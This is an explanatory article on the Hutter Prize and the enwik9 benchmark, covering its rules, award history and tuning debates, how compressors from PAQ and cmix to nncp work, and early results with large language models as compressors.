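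Unlike enwik8, enwik9 has a large group of articles on American towns in the middle of the file. A program apparently generated them from a table of census data. The word "Census" occurs 301,709 times in enwik9, more often than "he". These articles closely resemble one another and compress far better than the rest of the file.

Scores on the two files are therefore not comparable. Alexander Rhatushnyak's program phda9 compresses enwik8 to 1.20 bits per byte and enwik9 to 0.93. The town articles account for some of the difference. The larger file also gives a program more text to learn from, since strings recur throughout it.

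In 2006 Mahoney stripped the markup from enwik9, leaving only lower-case letters and single spaces, and ran 17 compressors on the cleaned text. Most of the best ones came within about 3 per cent of their rate on the raw file. Markup alone therefore did not explain a good score at the time, although the cleaned text still included the town articles.

### What counts towards the score

Under the Hutter Prize rules, an entrant submits a compressor and a self-extracting archive, which is a program that takes no input and writes out enwik9. The score S is the sum of the two sizes, even though the archive alone is enough to restore the file. The archive must contain its decoder and any dictionary or trained weights the decoder needs, and it may not fetch anything from a network or another file. This is a two-part code, so moving text from the compressed data into the program gains nothing.

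The current record holder is fx2-cmix. *Begin 30 Day Comment Period On Kaido Orav's fx2-cmix* gives its compressor size as 441,463 bytes and its archive size as 110,351,665 bytes. The total is 110,793,128 bytes, or 0.886 bits per byte of the original file.

The rules also limit a program to 10 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of temporary disk space, and it may not use a graphics processor (GPU). Its running time must stay under 70,000/T hours, where T is the computer's score on Geekbench 5, a standard speed test. One of the committee's test machines, an Intel laptop, scores about 1,427 on a single core, so the limit on that machine is 49 hours.

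The time limit has changed who won. In June 2021 the programmer Byron Knoll submitted cmix-hp, whose archive was about 1 per cent smaller than that of starlit, Artemiy Margaritov's entry from the previous month. The limit was then 50,000/T hours. The email exchange *Re: HKCP Time* (Hutter and Mahoney, 2021) covers test runs of both programs. Hutter told Knoll that cmix-hp was too slow "by any measure" and asked for a shorter running time, ideally half. Starlit had also overrun, taking 67 hours on a machine where the limit was 60, but Hutter made a one-time exception for it.

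Starlit won the award. Two years later Saurabh Kumar won the next one with fast cmix, although its archive was 33 kilobytes larger than Knoll's rejected one. Kumar improved on cmix-hp's speed, so the records partly reflect how cleverly programmers fit a known method into the time limit.

### The award formula and the one per cent hurdle

If L is the previous record and S the new one, the award is

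award = 500,000 euros × (1 − S/L)

For fx2-cmix, L was 112,578,322 bytes and S was 110,793,128. The ratio S/L is 0.98414, so the improvement is 1.586 per cent and the formula gives 7,929 euros. The actual award was 7,950 euros, which matches the formula with the improvement rounded to 1.59 per cent.

The smallest award is 1 per cent of the fund, or 5,000 euros, so a new entry must improve on the record by at least 1 per cent to win a prize. It must currently be smaller than 109,685,197 bytes, a saving of about 1.1 megabytes. In August 2006 Rudi Cilibrasi's raq8g improved on the first baseline by 0.9 per cent and won nothing.

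Awards do not reduce the fund. Before receiving the money, the winner must publish documented source code under an open licence, and the public must have at least 30 days to comment. Later entrants usually build on the published code. For example, fx2-cmix is a modified version of Orav's previous winning entry, fx-cmix.

### The record since 2006

The Hutter Prize page lists these baselines and winners. The first five rows are for enwik8 and the others for enwik9.

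| Date | Program | Author | Total size (bytes) | Improvement | Award (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | paq8f | Matt Mahoney | 18,324,887 | baseline | none |
| September 2006 | paq8hp5 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 17,073,018 | 6.8% | 3,416 |
| May 2007 | paq8hp12 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 16,481,655 | 3.5% | 1,732 |
| May 2009 | decomp8 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 15,949,688 | 3.2% | 1,614 |
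| November 2017 | phda9 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 15,284,944 | 4.17% | 2,085 |
| July 2019 | phda9 1.8 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 116,673,681 | baseline | none |
| May 2021 | starlit | Artemiy Margaritov | 115,352,938 | 1.1% | 9,000 |
| July 2023 | fast cmix | Saurabh Kumar | 114,156,155 | 1.04% | 5,187 |
| February 2024 | fx-cmix | Kaido Orav | 112,578,322 | 1.38% | 6,911 |
| September 2024 | fx2-cmix | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | 110,793,128 | 1.59% | 7,950 |

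The awards add up to 37,895 euros. The page's total of 29,945 euros omits the last award. Starlit's award is larger than the roughly 5,660 euros the formula alone would give. Slashdot's *New Hutter Prize Winner* reports that Margaritov received a 60 per cent bonus because so much time had passed since the previous record.

Rhatushnyak won four awards for compressing enwik8 from 1.47 to 1.22 bits per byte, a 16.6 per cent reduction over eleven and a half years. The enwik9 record has fallen by 5.0 per cent in the five years from the 2019 baseline to fx2-cmix. His first award was for a larger percentage gain than that, which came from six versions of one program in five weeks of 2006.

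Orav and Knoll received their award on 8 October 2024, according to the *fx2-cmix* repository. Two programs descended from fx2-cmix have appeared since: cmix-lex, by Ibrahim Marcouch, and cmix-obias, which builds on cmix-lex. The *cmix-obias* repository describes the program as a prize submission and reports that its archive restores enwik9 exactly, but gives no total size. As of June 2026, the prize page listed no award after Orav and Knoll's.

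### The same file without hardware limits

Progress could have slowed because little is left to find in the file, or because ordinary processors cannot run better methods within the time limit. Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark helps to separate the two explanations. It began in May 2006, a few months before the prize, and ranks programs by their results on enwik9, but offers no prize money. *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* adds the size of the zipped decompressor to that of the compressed file but sets no limit on time, memory or disk space.

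Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* included these results in March 2026. The times come from different machines, so they are only a rough guide.

| Program | Total size (bytes) | Bits per byte | Time to compress | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nncp 3.2 | 107,261,318 | 0.858 | 67 hours | 7.6 GB |
| cmix 21 | 108,244,767 | 0.866 | 173 hours | 31 GB |
| fx2-cmix | 110,351,665 | 0.883 | 76 hours | 8.8 GB |
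| durilca'kingsize | 127,784,888 | 1.022 | 23 minutes | 13 GB |
| gzip 1.3.5 | 322,630,796 | 2.581 | under 2 minutes | 1.6 MB |

The figure for fx2-cmix is slightly lower than in the prize's table because Mahoney does not count the compressor. nncp, which predicts with a neural network, beat fx2-cmix by only 2.8 per cent despite having no hardware limits. More computing helps, but the return is small. cmix took about 450 times as long as durilca'kingsize to produce a file 15 per cent smaller.

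The leading scores improved again later in 2026. *tufazip* (He, 2026) reports a total of 105,388,353 bytes, or 0.843 bits per byte, from a program that uses a neural network as its only predictor. That put tufazip second on Mahoney's list on 7 September. By 21 November about a dozen programs could beat it, all hybrids that combine neural networks with other kinds of predictor, according to *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* (Downing, 2026). tufazip takes about a week on two Nvidia B200 GPUs to compress the file and about another week to restore it, but its total is only 4.5 per cent smaller than fx2-cmix's.

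The enwik9 file could evidently be compressed further than the prize's limits had allowed. But even without limits, the gains have come a few per cent at a time.

### Tuning to a single file

After twenty years of work on the same text, the newest programs may be better only at compressing enwik9, not at compression in general. In the lecture slides on the prize, Fraser suspects that recent entries are overfitted to the file and asks whether a system that compresses it better is more intelligent. Fraser exempts PAQ8, the older family of programs that includes the 2006 baseline, from this suspicion.

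The rules allow this kind of tuning, and an entry may even reject every input except enwik9. But anything stored in the program, such as a list of common Wikipedia phrases, has to save more bytes than it occupies to improve the score.

This defence works for large amounts of stored text but not for small choices. Suppose a programmer tries 1,000 settings of a program and keeps the one that gives the smallest archive. Recording the choice takes about 10 bits, yet it might save thousands of bytes, some of them because of accidents of this particular file. The total description of enwik9 does get shorter, but the score doesn't show how much of the saving would carry over to a different encyclopedia, or even to a later copy of Wikipedia. fx2-cmix also reorders the articles to help compression, and that order is useless for any other text.

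Mahoney has tried a benchmark with data that nobody can prepare for in this way. His *Generic Compression Benchmark* uses the outputs of a million random Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers. Each machine follows randomly generated instructions for at most 256 steps and writes up to 256 bits. This step limit avoids the halting problem. The outputs average about 6.5 bytes each, including an end marker, so the file is about 6.5 megabytes. Anyone can generate a new file from a new random seed, and a compressor's score changes by less than 0.0005 from one file to the next. The idea comes from Solomonoff induction. A good compressor for such data would have to guess the short program that produced each string.

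Scores are sizes relative to the output of the program ppmonstr, so lower is better. gzip scored 1.31 and the uncompressed file 2.17. paq8hp12, which won the prize in 2007, had compressed enwik8 to a size 10 per cent smaller than the paq8f baseline. But on the random machines, in scores from 2008 and 2009, a version of it called paq8hp12any did slightly worse than paq8f, scoring 0.9823 to paq8f's 0.9783, even with twice the memory.

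That fits Fraser's suspicion, but it is weak evidence of overfitting to enwik9. The outputs of random machines contain no English, so even a program that had learned a lot about English in general would have no advantage in compressing them. A test for overfitting to enwik9 would need other English text that the programmers had not seen.

Fresh data did not end tuning either. The best results on the benchmark all used a preliminary step called uiq2_t4b, apparently written for the output of UIQ2, the program that generates the test files. That step alone shrank the data by 36 per cent. A new seed changes the strings but not the way the machines produce them, which programmers could study.

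*The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026) takes a more conventional approach, testing general-purpose compressors on hidden data with a memory limit of 8 gigabytes. Its organisers concluded that hidden tests and outside datasets, neither of which the Hutter Prize uses, are important for judging how well a compressor generalises.

### The charge for model size

Counting the program's size also keeps large language models out. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* that this has made the contest irrelevant to modern AI, which has improved mainly by training very large models on vast amounts of text.

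Gwern's example compares two models, one of which is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits on every byte of text. Since 0.01 bits is 0.00125 bytes, the larger model recovers its extra size only after

10¹² / 0.00125 = 8 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is 800 terabytes, or 800,000 files the size of enwik9. For enwik9 itself, the current record of 110.8 megabytes sets a stricter limit, because a larger program could not win even if it predicted the whole file perfectly. At one byte per parameter, that rules out any stored model with more than about 110 million parameters, including the small Qwen model that Greene tested.

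But the limit applies only to weights that the entrant has to send. tufazip's network has 163 million parameters, and its trained weights would not fit in the archive. The archive instead includes a smaller starting model of 4.33 megabytes, which adds 0.035 bits per byte to the score. The full network learns everything else from enwik9 by prequential coding, which uses more computing time to save bytes.

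Counting the decompressor's size therefore does not exclude large models as such, but it does exclude knowledge they gained from other text, unless that knowledge saves more bytes than it occupies. This is reasonable if the test is meant to reward programs for finding the regularities in this one file. It is unsuitable for ranking existing AI systems, because the size of their weights would affect the total far more than any difference in how well they predict.

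Gwern also objects to the hardware limits and points out that the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years. Gwern suggests that its most lasting contribution may be giving other researchers convenient test files, enwik8 and enwik9. In *Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll's fx2-cmix Wins 7950€ Hutter Prize Award!*, Bowery (2024) defends the restriction to one general-purpose processor, arguing that it rewards advances that apply widely, whatever hardware the industry favours at the time.

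Bowery's own list of the advances in fx2-cmix only partly supports this. One advance, skipping updates to the model when its error is already small, could speed up many learning programs. Others, such as converting Wikipedia's format faster and reordering the articles, are much more specific to this contest.

### A test on text that does not exist yet

Gwern proposes dropping the rule that counts a program's size towards its score and testing entries on future text instead. Entrants would train on a public copy of Wikipedia and then submit a frozen model of any size. The organisers would run all the models with the same computing budget, perhaps once a month, and score how well they predicted the edits made since submission, excluding vandalism and edit wars. Entrants could not hide the answers in their models, because the edits would be made after submission. Predicting which articles will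 change, and how, would require some knowledge of the world as well as of spelling and formatting.

In a second part of the proposal, every entrant would see the current champion's predictions alongside the text. Entrants would score only for bits saved beyond the champion's result, so copying its predictions would earn nothing. The aim is to keep every team from using its computing to relearn what the best model has already learned.

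Such a test would come closer to measuring the ability of current AI systems, but it would give up two useful features of the prize. enwik9 never changes, so anyone can run a program from 2006 and one from 2026 on the same data. Scores on each month's edits would depend on how predictable those edits were, so the organisers would have to rerun older models to tell progress from an easy month. Entrants also cannot alter enwik9, whereas anyone can edit Wikipedia. An entrant could make edits that their own model was sure to predict, and a vandalism filter would miss them if they were harmless.

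### Parameter Golf

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI ran a contest that tested language models on unseen text but still limited their size. Participants had at most ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs to train a model, and the training code and compressed weights together had to fit into 16 megabytes. Models were scored in bits per byte on held-out text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. According to the contest documentation on Mintlify, a model could use training data during the test only if the data fitted within the same 16 megabytes.

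OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest ran from 18 March to 30 April and offered a million dollars in computing credits, according to the leaderboard page on Mintlify. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 1,000 participants and 2,000 submissions. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (*Parameter Golf*, 2026) analysed 2,037 of the submissions and found that the best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 bits per byte.

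This 13.6 per cent gain in about six weeks is far larger than the improvement in the enwik9 record over five years, but the starting points were very different. OpenAI supplied a baseline for participants to improve, while the enwik9 baseline already reflected 13 years of competition. The scores are not comparable either, because the texts are different and Parameter Golf does not add the size of the model to the compressed size of the text. A 15-megabyte model receives no penalty relative to a 5-megabyte one, so participants had every reason to use all the space allowed.

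The held-out text makes it harder, but not impossible, to win by tuning to one file. OpenAI supplied the evaluation scripts, so participants could try many versions and keep those that happened to do well on the validation text. Gwern's main complaint also applies to Parameter Golf, since its 16-megabyte limit excludes models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

In all these contests, a good score partly reflects the intelligence of whoever wrote the program. Each of Rhatushnyak's four improvements to the enwik8 record reflected his understanding of the text as well as the program's ability to learn from it. AI agents can write these programs too. OpenAI describes Parameter Golf as "shaped by coding agents", and a project by ml-intern-explorers sets groups of language-model agents to work on compressing enwik8. The agents share plans and results on a message board, and the score is the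 size of the archive plus the zipped decompressor. A small archive from that project would be evidence that the agents can find regularities and write programs that exploit them, even if the compressor could do nothing else.

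## How the record-holding compressors work, from PAQ to online transformers

Every program near the top of the enwik9 rankings predicts the data piece by piece and passes its probabilities to an arithmetic coder. Most Hutter Prize winners build on PAQ, a series of open-source compressors that Mahoney began in the early 2000s. PAQ combines the predictions of many small models, while Fabrice Bellard's nncp trains one large neural network on the file during compression.

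### Many small models

PAQ predicts one bit at a time. Each of its models uses some part of the preceding data as context. The model estimates the probability that the next bit is a 1 from the bits that followed the same context earlier in the file. One model's context might be the last three bytes, and another's might be the letters of the current word so far, ignoring capitals. In a table, a model might use the entry directly above, which is often a better guide than the text immediately before. According to Mahoney, a PAQ program may have tens or hundreds of such models.

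A match model handles long repetitions. It finds the previous occurrence of the most recent six to eight bytes and predicts the byte that followed it. ZPAQ, a later member of the family, gives the predicted bit a probability of 1 − 1/(8L) after a match of L bytes, which is 0.992 for 16 bytes and 0.996 for 32. gzip exploits the same repetitions, but it must use bits to encode an explicit copy instruction. A match model only shifts the probabilities, and the other models can offset its prediction.

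Combining the forecasts is harder. Suppose we know how likely a car accident is in the dark and how likely one is in the rain, but have no figures for dark and rainy nights. Mahoney points out that we can't work out the risk on those nights from probability theory alone, because darkness and rain together could affect it in any way. But some kind of averaging is usually reasonable if it gives more weight to confident forecasts and to models that have been right before.

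### Mixing in log-odds

Since PAQ7, released in December 2005, the programs have averaged log-odds instead of probabilities. The log-odds of a probability p, which PAQ calls stretch(p), and the function that converts them back are

stretch(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

squash(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If model i gives probability pᵢ that the next bit is 1 and has weight wᵢ, the combined probability is

p = squash(Σ wᵢ × stretch(pᵢ))

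After coding the actual bit y, which is 0 or 1, the program adjusts every weight:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + λ × (y − p) × stretch(pᵢ)

Here λ is the learning rate, typically about 0.01, and y − p is the prediction error. Encoding the bit takes −log₂ p bits if it is a 1 and −log₂(1 − p) bits if it is a 0. The rule, which comes from calculus, moves each weight in the direction that would have made this number smaller.

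Suppose that model A gives a probability of 0.9, model B gives 0.3, and both have a weight of 0.5.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next bit is 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Log-odds | 2.197 | −0.847 |
| Weight before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight after, if the bit is 1 | 0.5074 | 0.4971 |
| Weight after, if the bit is 0 | 0.4854 | 0.5056 |

The weighted sum is 0.5 × 2.197 − 0.5 × 0.847 = 0.675, and squash(0.675) gives a combined probability of 0.663. If the bit is 1, it takes 0.59 bits to encode. The error is 0.337, so A's weight rises by 0.01 × 0.337 × 2.197 = 0.0074 and B's falls by 0.0029. If both models then made the same forecasts again, the combined probability would be 0.667. If the bit is 0, it takes 1.57 bits to encode and the weights move the other way. Each update is small, but the weights change after every one of enwik9's eight billion bits.

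A forecast of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so a model with no information has no influence. Confident forecasts have a large influence. Moving a forecast from 0.99 to 0.999 hardly affects an ordinary average, but it cuts the encoded length of a correctly predicted bit to a tenth, and the log-odds reflect this by rising from 4.6 to 6.9. The weights do not have to add up to 1. Two models that both give 0.9, each with a weight of 1, have combined odds of 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.988. This is right if they use independent evidence and too high if they rely on the same evidence, in which case the updates will lower their weights.

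### Layers of mixers

PAQ keeps many sets of weights and uses a small context, such as the previous byte, to select one. A single set would be a poor compromise, because a model of whole words is useful in the middle of a sentence but nearly useless in a column of numbers.

cmix, which Knoll has developed since 2013, takes this much further. Version 20 has 2,090 models and three layers of weights, according to Knoll, in *CMIX*. Several contexts each select a set of weights, and later layers mix the resulting predictions again. Each unit adjusts its own weights to shorten the code, so no error signal has to pass back from one layer to another, as it does in most neural networks.

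A final step, called secondary symbol estimation in PAQ, corrects systematic errors in the mixer's predictions. If the mixer tends to give a 1 a probability of 0.95 in some context where a 1 follows only 90 per cent of the time, a table entry for that context gradually moves the output towards 0.90.

Mahoney tracked the family's progress on the Calgary corpus, a standard set of 14 files totalling 3.1 million bytes. PAQ1 compressed it to 716,704 bytes in 2002. In 2007, PAQ8L compressed it to 595,586 bytes, which is 17 per cent smaller, but took about 28 times as long to run. One of the largest improvements came from PAQAR, Rhatushnyak's version of PAQ6, which reduced the size by 6.9 per cent, mainly by adding many more mixers and correction tables.

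### Word dictionaries

The prize-winning compressors first rewrite the text in a form that is easier to predict. A dictionary transform replaces each common English word with a code of one to three bytes, so a context of a few bytes can cover several words. It also converts capitals to lowercase letters preceded by a marker, so "The" and "the" can share statistics.

The dictionary has to be included with the decoder, and at first it could add more bytes than it saved. In Mahoney's benchmark, adding a dictionary to paq8f, the prize's first baseline, shrank the compressed enwik8 by 472,313 bytes but enlarged the zipped program by 770,496 bytes, so the total grew. Later programs compressed the dictionary itself. Knoll's 2021 entry, cmix-hp, used the dictionary from Rhatushnyak's phda9 and compressed it from 415,377 bytes to 78,127, according to Hutter and Mahoney's test logs.

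A dictionary helps most at the start of a file, when the models have seen little English. In a test reported in *Hutter Prize Entry "STARLIT" Open For Comments* (Bowery, 2021), Mahoney compressed the first million bytes of the Wikipedia file with the winning program, starlit. The result was 198,967 bytes without the dictionary and 179,224 with it, a reduction of 9.9 per cent. The dictionary takes up 78 kilobytes, more than the 19,743 bytes it saved in this test, but it adds less than 0.1 per cent to the archive of the one-gigabyte file.

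phda9 also contributed a transform for Wikipedia's markup, which later winners adapted. The version in the *fx2-cmix* repository converts some of the codes that web pages use for special characters into the characters themselves. Together with other rewriting, this leaves about 934 million bytes for the main program to compress.

### Putting similar articles together

Margaritov's starlit, the 2021 winner, reordered the articles to put similar ones next to each other. A compressor has limited memory, so when similar articles are far apart, what its models learned from one may be overwritten before they reach the next.

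To find a good order, Margaritov used Doc2Vec, which represents each document as a list of numbers and gives similar lists to documents with similar wording. Each article got 300 numbers, which made it a point in a 300-dimensional space. A program for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of places, then found a short path through all the points, and the compressor arranged the articles in that order.

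Storing the article order takes very little space. In cmix-hp, which inherited starlit's method, the list of article positions takes 200,076 bytes after compression and is part of the compressor. The file sizes in Mahoney's test show that the archive does not include it. The decoder does not need the list, because it can restore the original order by sorting the articles.

fx2-cmix has a newer order. Orav and Knoll obtained a list of 1,024 numbers for each article from voyage-large-2-instruct, a commercial neural network that represents the meaning of a text numerically. They reduced each list to a single number, sorted the articles by it and grouped them into clusters, keeping the original order within each cluster. Finally, they moved some kinds of page, including image descriptions and lists of ambiguous titles, to the end by hand.

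### A recurrent network in cmix

Programmers choose the contexts in PAQ, whereas a long short-term memory network (LSTM) can learn which parts of the earlier text matter. It processes the data in order and carries a set of numbers, called its state, from one step to the next. Trained gates control how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to add.

cmix has included an LSTM since version 12, released in November 2016. The network predicts whole bytes and learns during compression, like the rest of the program. Its output is one more forecast for the mixer to weigh. fx2-cmix also uses the byte that the LSTM considers most likely to select the weights in one of its mixers, so the network influences how much the other models count.

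The network is slow to run. In Mahoney's figures, version 12 takes about 50 per cent longer than version 11 to compress enwik9 by a further 1 per cent. Since the prize limits running time, an entrant who makes the rest of the program faster can use a larger network. *cmix-obias*, the 2026 submission, uses a larger network after a 76 per cent increase in speed. It also adds a small correction network that its developers trained in advance, whose weights take up 23,002 bytes.

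### Contexts for markup and grammar

Orav's two winning entries gave the models more information about their position in a page. The *fx-cmix* repository lists contexts for brackets, quotations, links, tables, columns, lists and templates (Wikipedia's reusable blocks of formatting). The program changes some of its contexts when it enters a table, and switches some predictors on or off depending on the current bracket or link.

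fx2-cmix added information about words. A stemmer, a set of rules that strips endings from words, reduces related forms to a common stem. The program also recognises types of word, including articles, conjunctions and prepositions, and keeps four separate streams of recent words. One contains every word in the sentence and starts again when the sentence ends. Another leaves out function words such as articles, conjunctions and prepositions, so "the history of the city" and "a history of a city" give the same context, the stems of "history" and "city". Words inside links, templates and brackets are sometimes left out of the streams too, because they interrupt the sentence.

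These contexts are built from real words, but the program compresses text made of dictionary codes. fx2-cmix therefore looks up each code as it goes and keeps a second copy of the text in real words. The decoder does the same.

### How much each addition saved

Developers rarely report how much each change saves. The best alternative is to compare successive versions, though most differ in several ways at once. The savings below are for enwik9.

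| Addition | Versions compared | Megabytes saved | Reduction | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | cmix 11 and 12 | 1.3 | 1.0% | possibly minor changes |
| Article reordering | cmix 18 and 19 | 4.2 | 3.7% | other improvements from cmix-hp |
| More memory for one model | starlit and cmix-hp | 1.2 | 1.1% | none reported |
| Markup contexts | fast cmix and fx-cmix | 1.6 | 1.4% | new dictionary, match model |
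| Word types and streams | fx-cmix and fx2-cmix | 1.8 | 1.6% | new article order, new transform |

Article reordering looks like the most valuable single idea. cmix 19 compressed the shorter file, enwik8, to only 345 bytes less than cmix 18 did, so nearly all of its gain depended on something specific to the longer file. That could be reordering, but it could also be extra memory, which matters more for longer text.

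Almost the only change Knoll made to starlit for the first version of cmix-hp was to give more memory to a component that uses prediction by partial match (PPM). PPM finds the longest recent context that has occurred before and predicts from the bytes that followed it. The extra memory alone made the archive more than 1 per cent smaller, about the same reduction as cmix got from adding the LSTM.

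### nncp: training a transformer while compressing

nncp dispenses with the hand-built models and relies on prequential coding. In its first version, which Bellard (2019) describes in *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks*, the encoder and decoder start with the same untrained network. After each symbol, both adjust their network's weights to make that symbol more likely in the same circumstances. Because the decoder repeats the training exactly, the archive does not need to contain the trained weights.

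In practice, nncp groups symbols into batches to update the weights less often. A symbol is usually part of a word and comes from a vocabulary of about 16,000 that a preprocessor builds from the file.

The weights are too large to store. Version 3 has 199 million parameters, which at one byte each would take nearly twice as much space as the whole compressed file.

If a rounding difference changed one probability slightly, the decoder could recover a wrong symbol, train on it and never match the encoder again. For the first version of his compressor, Bellard wrote a library that gives identical results on every processor. The second version used PyTorch, a standard neural network toolkit, which guarantees identical results only on the same hardware with the same software.

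In 2019 Bellard tried both an LSTM and a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, which directly weighs how relevant each earlier symbol in a limited window is to predicting the next. The LSTM compressed enwik8 better, to 1.35 bits per byte compared with the transformer's 1.45. Transformers were already ahead on the usual language-modelling tests, but those allow many passes over the training data. nncp has to predict each symbol before training on it, so a slow-learning network's early mistakes make the compressed file larger.

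The second version, which Bellard (2021) presents in *NNCP v2*, retrained the transformer on the most recent 10 million symbols after every 500,000, so it trained on each part of the file about 20 extra times. The decoder can repeat this training because it has already decoded the same text. The larger model, with 187 million parameters, compressed enwik9 to 112.2 million bytes, 3 per cent smaller than cmix 18's output.

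On enwik8, by contrast, cmix remained slightly ahead. The latest versions in Mahoney's table show the same split, where cmix's output is 2.0 per cent smaller on enwik8 and nncp's is 1.2 per cent smaller on enwik9. One likely reason is that cmix starts with its programmers' knowledge of text, in the form of contexts and a dictionary, while nncp has to learn almost everything from the file and so benefits more from a longer one. The files also differ in content, which may contribute to the split.

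### Running times

On Mahoney's benchmark, nncp takes 67 hours to compress enwik9 even with an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, about 2,400 times as long as gzip's 101 seconds. Restoring the file takes nncp 66 hours and gzip 17 seconds. On an ordinary processor, phda9 takes 24 hours to compress the file and another 24 to restore it.

gzip restores files quickly because its decoder only follows instructions to copy strings and look up codewords. In PAQ, cmix and nncp, the decoder has to make every prediction and repeat every weight update, so restoring the file takes about as long as compressing it.

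fx2-cmix took 76 hours to restore enwik9 on Mahoney's laptop. Orav and Knoll report 65 hours on a rented server, where the prize's limit was 68. During the test of the earlier fx-cmix, the laptop lost a quarter of its 60 hours to waiting, mainly for data to move between memory and disk. The times therefore say as much about memory and disks as about the amount of calculation.

### What the programs have learned

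Some of the gains almost certainly come from compressing formatting, since programmers wrote transforms and contexts specifically for it. Formatting could account for much more. fx2-cmix improved on the previous record by 14.3 million bits, and enwik9 has 243,426 pages, so a program that saved 59 bits on each page's header would match the entire improvement without predicting any sentence better.

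Grammar probably helps too. Orav and Knoll credit the new word types with large improvements but don't say how many bytes they saved. Fraser describes these additions as simple part-of-speech information, stemming and lists of very common words. The programmers supplied the categories, and the program learned how useful they are for predicting the next word, which is a smaller achievement than discovering that English has articles and prepositions. nncp has no such list and still produces a smaller file. It may have learned similar regularities without help, or its file may be smaller for other reasons.

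Grouping articles by meaning has helped compression, but the knowledge needed to do it came from outside the compressor. For fx2-cmix, a separate neural network, trained on other text, identified similar articles. Its size does not count towards the score, because the compressor needs only the resulting list. Adjacent articles on similar subjects are likely to share names and phrases, so the compressor may benefit from the order just by matching strings, without representing meaning.

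Some savings have nothing to do with language. Margaritov tuned the random starting values of starlit's LSTM for one kind of AMD processor, and estimated that this explained about 30 kilobytes of the difference between starlit's result and Knoll's result on another machine. Giving an existing model more memory saved over a megabyte.

We cannot separate these sources by looking at the size of the final file. In Mahoney's table for March 2026, nncp, cmix, fx2-cmix and jax-compress, which relies on an LSTM, all compress enwik9 to between 107 and 114 million bytes. Programs with such different designs could have learned quite different things and still produce files within 6 per cent of each other in size. Gwern argues that compressing a fixed encyclopedia mostly tests how well a program learns local regularities in the text, but we cannot confirm that from file size either.

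Other measurements could show where a compressor's savings come from. A programmer could remove one component at a time and compress the file again, although each run of fx2-cmix takes about three days. With arithmetic coding, it is also possible to calculate how much each input bit adds to the compressed size, so one run would be enough to divide that size among headers, tables, links and prose. Comparing two programs on the prose alone would show whether the better one had improved at anything besides formatting.

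A third possibility is to look at the text a compressor generates. gmix, the successor to cmix, compresses enwik9 to 122.5 million bytes, including the decoder. Knoll explains that it can also continue a prompt by choosing each bit according to its own predictions. Mahoney notes that it stops learning while it generates text, because otherwise the output would degrade into repetitive loops. This text could show whether gmix stays on topic or makes verbs agree with their subjects, but not how many bytes either ability saves.

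## Large language models as compressors of text, audio and DNA, 2023 to 2026

nncp learns nearly all the regularities it uses from the file it is compressing. A large language model has already learned from far more text than any test file contains, and its weights can stay fixed during compression. Three projects paired such models with an arithmetic coder in 2023: Bellard's ts_zip, LLMZip by Valmeekam and colleagues, and the work of Delétang and colleagues. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) credits all three with showing that language models can compress text effectively. LLMZip used a model with 7 billion parameters from Meta's Llama family. Delétang and colleagues also tried their text models on speech and photographs, which were unlike anything in the training data.

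### How a text model compresses sound and images

The team assembled one gigabyte of each kind of data. The text was enwik9, the speech came from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings, and the images came from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Because the models could handle only a short context, the team cut everything into chunks of 2,048 bytes and compressed each chunk independently of the others. An image chunk is a greyscale patch of 32 by 64 pixels, flattened into a single line of bytes. A speech chunk has one byte per sample and 16,000 samples per second, so it lasts 0.13 seconds. (The paper gives 64 milliseconds, which would fit the original two-byte samples.)

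The models accept only text. A byte can have 256 values, but only the first 128 correspond to ASCII characters, which are basic letters, digits and punctuation. The team therefore halved every byte of sound or image data and stored the remainder, a single bit, uncompressed. A pixel of brightness 131 becomes 65, the ASCII code for A, with a remainder of 1. A fraction of a second of speech becomes a string of meaningless characters.

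A tokenizer then splits the string into tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, and the model gives each possible next token a probability. The team had access to only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, so it rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. A working compressor would also need a way to encode tokens outside the top 100. The arithmetic coder then uses the probabilities to encode the tokens, as it would for English.

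The compression rates in the table exclude the model weights. The last column shows how much the weights would add to each rate, at two bytes per parameter. The conventional compressors compressed whole files, while the neural networks compressed chunks. FLAC is the standard lossless format for audio, PNG is a common one for images, and LZMA2 is a stronger general-purpose compressor than gzip.

| Compressor | enwik9 | LibriSpeech | ImageNet | Added by weights |
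|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 0.323 | 0.364 | 0.707 | 0 |
| LZMA2 | 0.230 | 0.299 | 0.579 | 0 |
| FLAC | 0.895 | 0.309 | 0.619 | 0 |
| PNG | 0.429 | 0.322 | 0.585 | 0 |
| Small transformer (3.2 million parameters) | 0.170 | 2.282 | 2.158 | 0.006 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0.089 | 0.231 | 0.534 | 14 |
| Chinchilla (1 billion) | 0.113 | 0.249 | 0.622 | 2 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion) | 0.083 | 0.210 | 0.480 | 140 |

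Without the weights, the largest Chinchilla, a model from Google DeepMind, has the best rate on all three kinds of data. It beats FLAC on speech and PNG on images, although its training data consisted of web pages, books and code. (The paper's abstract gives even lower rates for it, 0.164 on speech and 0.434 on images, but these disagree with the paper's own table.)

On speech, a rate of 0.210 is 1.68 bits per eight-bit sample. The team stored one of those bits, the remainder, uncompressed, so the model encoded the sample's other seven bits in about 0.68 bits.

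### Counting the weights

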